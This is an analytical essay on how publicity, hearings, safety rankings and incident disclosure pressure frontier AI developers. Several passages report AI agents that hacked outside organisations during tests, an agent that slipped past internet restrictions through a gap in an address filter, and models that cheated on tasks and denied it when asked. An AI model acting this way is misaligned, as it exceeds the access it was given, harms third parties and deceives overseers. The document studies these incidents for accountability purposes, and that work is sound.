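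Other hearings have an effect only later. In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were publishing leaked documents showing that one of the companies had known it was since the 1960s. The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury and charged none of them. But state attorneys general sued the industry, lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal records, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The documents contributed far more to the settlement than the testimony did, though the sworn denials made them more damaging.

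These cases are famous because something happened, so they are weak evidence of how often hearings work. They do suggest that a hearing might work when the committee already has evidence of misconduct. The Senate had the findings against Wells Fargo before Stumpf testified, and Carl Levin had Goldman Sachs's emails. The senators who questioned Altman in 2023 had no record of misconduct to put to him. A committee that calls him in 2027 could ask him under oath why OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in California's complaint.

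## Reputation as pressure on companies where no rule applies

Bad publicity can harm a company in ways that don't depend on a court or regulator. Customers may leave, employees may resign, job candidates may decline offers, and investors may pay less for its shares. Managers may also behave better than the law requires because they fear that a scandal would lead to regulation.

Technology companies have sometimes changed their products in response to public complaints alone. In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written answers above some search results, and one of them suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The answer spread on social media, and Google adjusted the feature. In 2019 *The Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to private recordings from Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple apologised and began asking for users' permission first. Both faults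 were easy to understand and fairly cheap to fix. But customers can't easily tell how carefully a developer has tested a model for dangerous abilities, and careful testing is expensive.

### When safety pays

In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) use evolutionary game theory to study whether news coverage could make developers choose safety in this harder situation. They model companies and customers as populations whose members gradually copy whichever strategy is earning more.

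In each round of the game, one user meets one developer, who has made either a safe or an unsafe product. A safe product costs the developer an extra c_c to make. If the user adopts the product, the developer earns b_c whether it is safe or not. The user gains b_u from a safe product and loses a larger amount, c_u, from an unsafe one.

Users cannot tell which kind of product they are being offered. They can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow the media's advice. Accurate media investigate developers and judge them correctly with probability q, but following them subtracts c_i from the user's payoff. Following careless media involves no such deduction, but they are right only half the time.

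| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe product | User's payoff, unsafe product | Developer's payoff, safe product | Developer's payoff, unsafe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt nothing | 0 | 0 | −c_c | 0 |
| Adopt everything | b_u | −c_u | b_c − c_c | b_c |
| Follow careless media | 0.5 b_u | −0.5 c_u | 0.5 b_c − c_c | 0.5 b_c |
| Follow accurate media | q b_u − c_i | −(1 − q) c_u − c_i | q b_c − c_c | (1 − q) b_c |

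Against most users, a developer who pays for safety simply loses c_c, because those users would have made the same choice anyway. Only followers of accurate media treat the two kinds of product differently. They adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, so safety earns the developer an extra (2q − 1) b_c from each of them. Safety therefore pays when the share of users who follow accurate media is greater than

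c_c / ((2q − 1) b_c).

Suppose b_c is 0.4 and the media are right 90% of the time. Each user who follows the media is then worth an extra 0.32 to a safe developer. If safety costs 0.1, about 31% of users must follow the media before safety is worthwhile for the developer. If it costs 0.2, the share rises to 62.5%, and if it costs more than 0.32, safety isn't worthwhile even if every user follows the media. Less accurate reporting also raises the required share. If the media are right only 70% of the time, 62.5% of users must follow them even when safety costs 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the quantities for a frontier developer, but they show that a minority of users can be enough if safety costs little and reporting is accurate.

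If reputational pressure makes most products safe, it also gives users a reason to stop checking. Suppose a user loses 0.8 from an unsafe product, gains 0.4 from a safe one, and gives up 0.05 per product to follow media that are right about 90% of safe products and 90% of unsafe ones. Compared with adopting everything, checking avoids an average loss of 0.72 per unsafe product. But the user gives up 0.05 every time, and false warnings take away another 0.04 on average per safe product. Once more than about 88% of products are safe, these losses exceed the benefit of checking, and the user does better to trust everyone.

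The result is a cycle. When many users check, developers make safe products. Users then stop checking, and some developers cut costs because hardly anyone will notice. As unsafe products spread, checking becomes worthwhile again. If this resembles reality, a developer's conduct is most likely to get worse when people are least worried about it. Users in this cycle have a good reason to stop paying attention, unlike the public in Downs's issue-attention cycle, which gets bored.

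The population can also get stuck in full defection, where every developer makes unsafe products and every user refuses them. With the same numbers, checking is worthwhile only if at least about 30% of products are safe. Below that, users do better to refuse everything, which leaves developers with no reason to make safe products. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the game from 1,172,286 starting mixtures of strategies, with safety and checking each costing 0.1, and 38.6% of the runs ended in full defection. Small differences in the starting point can decide the outcome. When safety cost 0.2, the population cycled if half the developers made safe products at the start and collapsed if 45% did.

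Real markets do not start from a randomly chosen mixture, so the 38.6% is not the probability that one will collapse. In a second version of the game, with 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally try a new strategy at random, the population escaped full defection even when it started there. Frontier AI is also far from a market in which everybody refuses the product. Pew's figures on use and trust suggest that many people use products from companies they distrust, which is the situation developers can exploit in the game.

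The game's main limitation is that it covers only harm to the product's users. It could describe a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or leaks its users' conversations. But when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, ChatGPT users lost nothing and had no selfish reason to switch. The same is true of most of the catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent, since their victims need not be customers. Customers might still leave on principle, but the game gives no reason to expect it.

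### What happened when regulators publicised violations

The best field evidence on publicity comes from American workplaces. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects them, adopted a nearly uniform rule for press releases. If an inspection led to fines above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, the regional office would normally send local newspapers and trade publications a release naming the employer and describing the violations.

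*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares workplaces near an employer fined just above OSHA's cutoff for publicity with workplaces near an employer fined just below it, in each case following other workplaces in the same industry and area as the fined employer. Fines depend partly on chance, such as how strict the inspector is, so an employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000. The main difference is that the first is far more likely to appear in the local paper. Comparing all the employers that OSHA publicised with all those it did not would be misleading, because the publicised employers had committed worse violations.

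An OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres, with a smaller effect further away, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy. A typical inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace, according to the American Economic Association. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have to conduct 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Injuries also fell, so employers were not just hiding problems better from inspectors.

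Employers may have had several reasons to improve. David Michaels, who ran OSHA from 2009 to 2017, said in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* that some may have taken a press release as a reminder to do the right thing, while others may have wanted to avoid an inspection. Johnson thinks employers mainly feared how their own workers would respond. In slides on the study, Johnson (2022) reports larger effects where local newspapers were strong and much larger effects where unions were strong. The union result fits Johnson's explanation but does not rule out fear of inspection, because OSHA also inspects workplaces after employees complain, and unions can help employees file complaints.

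Either way, the study is not a clean test of reputation without rules. OSHA was publicising breaches of the law, for which it had already fined somebody. An early version of the study, Johnson (2013), in *Does Publicizing Enforcement Deter Future Crime?*, sets out why this matters. An employer who neglects safety there faces an expected cost equal to

chance of inspection × (fine + chance of publicity × damage to reputation).

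An employer with no chance of being inspected has nothing to lose by breaking the rules, however much it values its reputation. Publicity makes inspections a stronger deterrent but cannot replace them. Likewise, an AI developer's reputation is at risk only if someone it doesn't control can find out what it did.

OSHA also had published standards, so an employer who read about a neighbour's unguarded machine could check their own. Frontier developers mostly write their own standards, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has broken them. For example, a newspaper reader is unlikely to be able to settle the dispute between the Midas Project and OpenAI over whether certain safeguards applied to a model.

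Reporters writing about OSHA's releases could rely on official findings. News about frontier developers more often comes from the companies themselves, former employees or victims. Governments have begun to produce their own findings, but these do not always help customers choose between developers. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A customer who left one developer over this would have had to switch to another whose model also cheated.

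One press release had as much effect as 210 inspections largely because it reached many workplaces at once. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they already watch one another closely, so news about one of them reaches fewer companies, and those companies learn less from it. But a single frontier developer can affect far more people than one of those workplaces can, so even a small improvement could be valuable.

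Johnson's early results also suggest that each new release had less effect the longer the policy had been in place, as employers learned what to expect. Frequent AI scandals could lose their effect in the same way.

Pressure from workers may be stronger in AI than in the industries Johnson studied, because frontier researchers are scarce and can easily move to a rival. If any group can punish a developer for harming outsiders, it is probably the developer's own researchers.

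### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI gave in to this kind of pressure in May 2024, when it abandoned agreements that barred former employees from criticizing it. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who had seen the terms, wrote that the ban lasted for life and that former employees could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Those who refused to sign risked losing equity that was probably worth millions of dollars.

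Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision. Within days Vox obtained company documents signed by Altman and other senior executives. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, the documents "suggest Altman did know". The next day, about a week after Piper's first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and confirmed that it was releasing most of them from the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

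This is the clearest case of publicity changing a frontier developer's conduct. Altman said that OpenAI had already been revising its exit paperwork for about a month, but that would explain only a change for people leaving in the future, not the decision to release those who had signed years earlier. OpenAI is unlikely to have already planned that release for the week of the publicity.

However, the circumstances were unusually favourable to OpenAI's critics. Piper had documents, so OpenAI could not dispute what the terms said. Current employees could see that the same terms would apply to them if they left, and OpenAI needed them to stay. The company also lost little by giving up a power it had never used, so c_c in the game was close to zero. The case does not show that a developer would give up months of research to satisfy its critics.

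### Whether publicity caused the training pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were much more expensive. On 18 August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also expanded its monitoring of models in training, and estimated that this monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

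OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The other was evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI did not mention public pressure, but companies seldom do, and by then it had received the letters from House Democrats and from state attorneys general, who wanted its hacking tests stopped. Members of Congress were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

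The order of events suggests that publicity was not necessary for every pause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the company paused its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. That pause came before the outcry over Hugging Face. OpenAI also says that immediately after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It would have had good reason to do so even if nobody outside the company had known, because the agents might have done the same thing again. The two-week pause is harder to attribute because it followed several forms of pressure.

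The second training pause is more informative. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The agent had found a gap in the filter on the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the company judged the incident less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the public on 25 September. But by OpenAI's own account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause began on the day of the incident and lasted until 1 October, so news of the escape cannot have caused it.

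Fear of news coverage might still have prompted OpenAI's response. The company had just been criticized for two months for losing control of its agents, and its managers must have known how a second escape would look if they carried on as normal and someone leaked it. The employers in Johnson's study also improved before anyone had written about them. The timing shows that OpenAI wasn't reacting to publicity about this incident, but earlier publicity could still have influenced how seriously it took the incident.

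California says OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents to the public, and those incidents would allow a better test of whether safety or reputation led the company to pause work. If OpenAI also paused after undisclosed incidents that were about as serious, that would suggest it was concerned about safety. If it paused only after incidents it expected people to hear about, reputation would be the better explanation. California's lawsuit may eventually produce the records needed to find out.

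It is similarly unclear whether reputational pressure led Anthropic to pause. In August, after OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reports. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 2 September the company had disclosed a temporary pause in some of its own training. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. A rival's pause can make a company that keeps going look reckless, particularly one that advertises its caution. But Anthropic's models had hacked other organisations too, so it had much the same practical reasons to stop as OpenAI.

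Whatever the cause, some changes outlasted the pauses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed in the September incident. By November, OpenAI said that frontier training ran without live internet access and that a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These specific changes to how the company works go further than a promise to be careful, though outsiders still have to take OpenAI's word that the system works.

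OpenAI also wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use, as a goal. A goal is easier to abandon than a piece of equipment, and OpenAI may have less reason to keep working towards this one if critics lose interest.

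Publicity may also affect how a company meets an existing obligation. OpenAI's agreement with California required its nonprofit to appoint, by late October 2026, another director who did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September it chose Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, calls this more of a "PR move" than proactive governance. Even if that is right, the nonprofit may have chosen a more independent-minded director than it would have with less public attention.

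### Public rankings

Ranking developers by safety should make reputation more effective, because customers and recruits no longer have to interpret technical reports themselves. In the game, this lowers c_i. But rankings cannot remove the cycle. With the earlier numbers, users would stop checking once about 95% of products were safe, even if accurate information were free, because false warnings would then do more harm than true ones prevented.

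The best-known ranking of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades the companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first of nine with a C+ and a score of 2.66, where 4.0 is an A. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

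The July report found that the largest developers had weakened important safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They did this while the index was grading them, so it probably did not put much pressure on them. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) says they had done so "quietly", which suggests that they expected some embarrassment, but not enough to stop them. Competition gave them a strong reason to loosen their commitments, and a poor grade apparently did not outweigh it. They might have weakened their commitments further without the index, but nobody can observe that.

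Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also the top three in the previous edition, which Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) describes. Below them, Meta has since risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta may have risen because it wanted a better grade, but between the two editions SB 53 also began to require large developers to publish safety plans. xAI faced the same index and law and still fell, so neither was enough to make a company improve its position.

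A company can also improve its grade without making its models much safer. Publishing another policy document is far easier than learning how to control a system more capable than its makers, and a ranking that gives credit for documents partly measures how much companies choose to publish. The best grade for sharing information was a B+, while the best for existential safety, meaning preparation for the most extreme dangers, was a D+.

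Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests AI models directly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 sets of tests. One measures how often an AI agent cheats while doing ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

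Unlike the British finding that all five models cheated, these figures give customers a reason to prefer one model to another. A business that wants an agent to handle its accounts has an interest in whether the agent cheats, and its contract may be worth more to a developer than thousands of individual subscriptions. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) explains the worry that a model that cheats when little is at stake may also cheat when much more is. Cheating is one of the few safety problems on which the interests of customers and outsiders are largely the same.

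The tracker is less useful for judging whole companies. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, cheating in 62.8% of runs, so a customer who chose Google because of Neon's score and then used Flash would be misled. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst overall. Their developers may also be harder to pressure, because many of their users never pay them.

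There is also a question about Gray Swan's independence, because one of its founders, Zico Kolter, is a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, and an OpenAI model ranked first. That doesn't make the result wrong, and Gray Swan publishes an independence policy. But outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly while the questions stay private, so they have to trust Gray Swan more than they otherwise would.

The tracker is too new to have changed anyone's conduct. Developers already had reasons to reduce cheating, since an agent that cheats is a bad product. Before the tracker existed, the cheating rate of Google's models had already fallen a lot between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models. A further drop in Google's next model will not by itself show that the ranking worked.

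## Whether scrutiny makes developers disclose more or less

Reputation can discipline a developer only for faults that people hear about, but often only the developer knows about a fault. Public attention could make companies more willing to report their own failures, or more eager to hide them.

One argument for openness is that if outsiders know a company has tested its models and won't publish the results, they will suspect the results are bad. A company with fairly good results therefore gains by publishing. This makes the remaining silent companies look worse, so more of them publish, until only the company with the worst results has a reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if outsiders know there is something to publish. If they don't know that an incident happened, the pressure to disclose it has to come from the company's fear of exposure.

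The opposite argument is that scrutiny discourages disclosure, because a company that reports a failure attracts headlines and letters from Congress, while a rival that doesn't report the same failure avoids both. Staff may then learn to write down less and to look less hard for failures.

A simple calculation shows when each argument holds. Suppose bad publicity about an incident costs a company D whenever the incident comes out, and a company that hid it loses a further C if outsiders expose it. If the chance of exposure is p, silence costs p(D + C) on average, while disclosure costs D. Disclosure is cheaper when

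p > D / (D + C).

If being caught hiding an incident would do a company twice as much damage as disclosing it, the company does better to disclose when the chance of exposure is above 50%. If being caught would do only a quarter more damage, the chance has to be above 80%. Public attention increases the damage from both disclosure and exposure. If it increases them in the same proportion, these thresholds don't change, and attention encourages disclosure only by making exposure more likely, because more reporters and researchers are looking.

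A legal duty to report lowers the threshold for disclosure by adding a penalty for silence. A rival's disclosure can also lower it, because it prompts outsiders to look for similar cases and makes the next company's admission less shocking. The calculation leaves out conscience and the wish to warn other developers, which matter to some of the people who decide.

### How the incidents of 2026 came out

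In 2026, models from four American developers entered real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases happened in tests from one contractor, Irregular, which had left internet access open by mistake. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test the company was running itself. In a separate OpenAI case, agents filled a disused German website with messages.

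| Incident | When the company knew | When the public learned | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (culprit) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three incidents | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta, one incident | Probably late July | 5 August | The Information, then Meta |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Weeks before the public | 4 September | Outside researchers |
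| Anthropic, a fourth incident | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Google, three incidents | Late July | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |

OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI's role was likely to come out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, found evidence three days later that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

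Anthropic is the best case for the optimistic argument. It says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's announcement led it to search 141,006 of its own test runs. The two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing, so they were unlikely to expose it. But Anthropic had also told Irregular, which worked for its rivals, so it no longer fully controlled whether the incidents became public. Disclosure also let it compare itself favourably with OpenAI by pointing out that it had found the incidents itself and that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

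The press gave Anthropic limited credit for this. Fortune's headline for *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) included the detail that two of the three victims "didn't even notice". An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* (2026) joked that Anthropic was boasting of three break-ins to OpenAI's one. When Anthropic published more in August, TechSpot mocked its "corpo-speak".

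Legislators also questioned the companies whose incidents they knew about. House Democrats sent their August letters to OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senator Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, wrote to Meta two days after the company confirmed its incident (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026). She said she appreciated that Meta had shared its preliminary findings, then asked 18 sets of questions, including why it had not disclosed any earlier incidents. Meta had published very little. It confirmed the incident on the day The Information reported it, in a statement that Huo (2026) called brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

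Google avoided those questions in August because the public did not know about its three incidents. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google contacted the affected organisations, but told the public only after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives Google's reason for not disclosing the incidents earlier: the model had made a mistake of identity and then stopped, so the case was not "misalignment", meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions.

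Google probably misjudged its interest in staying silent, if it was thinking about publicity at all. Had it disclosed in early August, it would have been the fourth company in three weeks to report much the same thing. In September the coverage was about Google alone, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) mentioned the months of silence in its headline. But if the *Journal* had not found out, staying silent would not have hurt Google.

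For the same reason, the table cannot show which incentive is stronger. It includes cases in which a company disclosed and cases in which concealment failed, but none in which concealment worked. There may be many such cases if California is right that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed most of its incidents.

Exposure changed what OpenAI said it would disclose in future. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on the German wiki. The next day, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode. Eleven days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026), along with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin's (2026) article was headlined *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, with no mention of the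 new policy. Any company considering a similar policy could expect headlines about its incidents too.

A voluntary policy also lets the company decide which incidents it covers. OpenAI's policy covers misalignment, a category from which Google excluded its own incidents. A company's first classification can be unreliable. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, but it withdrew that judgement on 9 September, having concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the targets were real. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed until scrutiny from METR, an outside evaluator, led it to assemble records.

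### What developers publish when nothing has gone wrong

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the wages of people who prepare their training data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in 2024. The average was 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

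IBM came first with 95. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. Wan and colleagues suggest that the best-known developers do enough to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no incentive to lead. Public attention can't explain IBM's score, because IBM attracts far less of it than OpenAI. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may want documentation before they sign a contract.

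The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much more secretive developers became. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 companies submitted reports, some containing facts they had not published before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that for the 2025 edition the researchers made several indicators more demanding and added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, all of which scored below the average. But Meta's own score also fell, from 60 to 31. The new entrants cannot explain that drop, though the more demanding indicators may explain part of it.

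These scores suggest that attention alone does not make companies more open, since the developers were much better known in 2025 than in 2023 but their average score was barely higher. Some scrutiny gives them a reason to publish less. Companies are especially secretive about training data, and authors and publishers have sued several of them for copying their work. A detailed list of sources would help both rivals and the plaintiffs.

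### What METR saw and what it could publish

A developer can also open its records to an evaluator without opening them to the public. Anthropic has gone further in this than most, sometimes with unflattering results. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report drew heavily on evidence Anthropic had not made public.

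In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

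That reason is plausible, because evidence of what makes research faster could be as useful to rivals as to the public, and Anthropic supports slowing the race. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same reason, and readers of the redacted version can't tell which motive the company has. They have to trust METR, which saw the evidence but needs Anthropic's permission to see more next time. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in print, which is some reassurance.

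OpenAI set tighter limits on its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research. It asked the two research organisations to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini, although the behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face had begun in May. The reviewers still received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and METR praised this as a precedent. OpenAI's own report left out the instructions it had given the agents. Yet it did disclose that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. This was damaging to OpenAI, and the public had little chance of discovering it independently.

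Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which covers 13 organisations, finds that developers increasingly share information privately and that public reporting is uneven. Evaluators and officials may therefore learn more while the public learns little. Private disclosure can still support accountability if the recipient can impose consequences, which the European Commission can do but METR can't.

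### Developers that few people watch

The 2026 cases do not show that other developers' models behave better. Anthropic found its incidents because it had kept records and searched them, eventually scanning about 481 million transcripts. A developer that keeps fewer records, or never searches them, has nothing to disclose. Outside evaluators also concentrate on the same few companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). It did not include xAI or the Chinese developers.

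Fame and nationality are poor predictors of how much a developer discloses. In the 2025 index, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, close to Meta and OpenAI, while xAI, an American company with a world-famous owner, scored 14. Companies with a reputation for caution do not always cooperate either. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports and that the researchers had to prepare the rest, including Anthropic's.

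Makers of open-weight models face a different kind of scrutiny, because anyone can download the model and test it without the company's help. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models this way. It found that agents running on the most secure of them were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. The US government wants American companies to win, but other researchers can check the center's results on the same models. They can't download a record of training and internal testing, though, which is when the 2026 incidents occurred. A company that releases a model's weights also isn't necessarily open about how it made them. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all released weights but scored below the index's average.

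Chinese developers also answer to their own government. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Foreign customers learn little from these reports, because they are not meant for the public and the rules may not cover a model that attacks someone else's systems.

Uneven scrutiny distorts any comparison that relies on public incidents. A customer who counted the incidents in the table would rank Anthropic among the worst developers and xAI among the best, but the count mostly reflects who looked for incidents, who disclosed them and whom reporters pursued. In the game described earlier, developers benefit from safety only if the media judge products correctly more than half the time. If news coverage follows disclosures rather than conduct, the media can be right less often than that, and customers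 who follow the news will then reward the less careful company.

The leading companies arguably deserve the closest scrutiny, since their models can do the most damage and reporters have limited time. This is a reason to run more tests and inspections at those companies, but not to assume that other companies have a clean record because they disclose nothing.

### Whether compulsory reporting would help

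Requiring every developer to report would remove much of the disadvantage of being candid. A company would no longer have to wonder whether its rivals were keeping quiet about the same thing, and it would risk a fine if it kept quiet itself. In her letter, Blunt Rochester asked for such obligations in federal law.

It is unclear whether existing reporting duties would have covered the 2026 cases. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the German wiki incident did not clearly fit either category, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). California's SB 53 covers loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside both categories. In *Designing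 Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define an incident more broadly, as an event that caused or could have caused harm. This definition would cover near misses, but it would also lead to many more reports and more arguments over what could have happened.

A wider definition of incidents is useless if nobody recognises or looks for them. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' internal reporting systems captured only 14% of the cases in which care had harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Staff often did not think that what had happened was reportable. An AI developer could deliberately capture fewer incidents by monitoring its tests less. A law would therefore also have to require developers to keep records and search them.

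It could also require testers to report incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that when a Claude model misbehaved in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute reported the incident itself. Irregular, a private contractor, told its clients about incidents, and Google then did not disclose them for about seven weeks. If Irregular had also been required to tell a regulator, the regulator would have known about the incidents even while the public did not.

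Airlines in the United States must report accidents and certain serious incidents to federal investigators. Pilots and other staff can also report smaller mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This gives people a reason to report errors that nobody else would have discovered. An equivalent policy for AI would treat developers leniently if they promptly report a near miss and penalize them heavily if they hide it.

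Confidentiality makes reporting incidents less damaging for companies, but it keeps customers and voters from learning what happened. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A regulator could instead publish each report, with the company's name, after a fixed delay long enough for victims to repair their systems. The delay would also let companies correct their first accounts, as Anthropic had to do after six weeks.

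## Blame and praise directed at individual leaders

Reporting laws apply to companies, but the public mostly hears about the people who run them. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis give interviews, appear on magazine covers and take much of the blame. This may help accountability, because a person is easier to question than a corporation, but it may also turn arguments about rules into arguments about a leader's character.

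In *Weathering the billionaire backlash*, Pepper Culpepper (2026) makes the case for blaming individuals. He argues that most voters do not think about the economy in terms of structures and that "their interest alights on people with faces". He gave Gultasli the example of AI companies that build data centres without local approval. Planning law and energy prices are complicated, but people recognise Sam Altman, so he becomes a focus for their anger.

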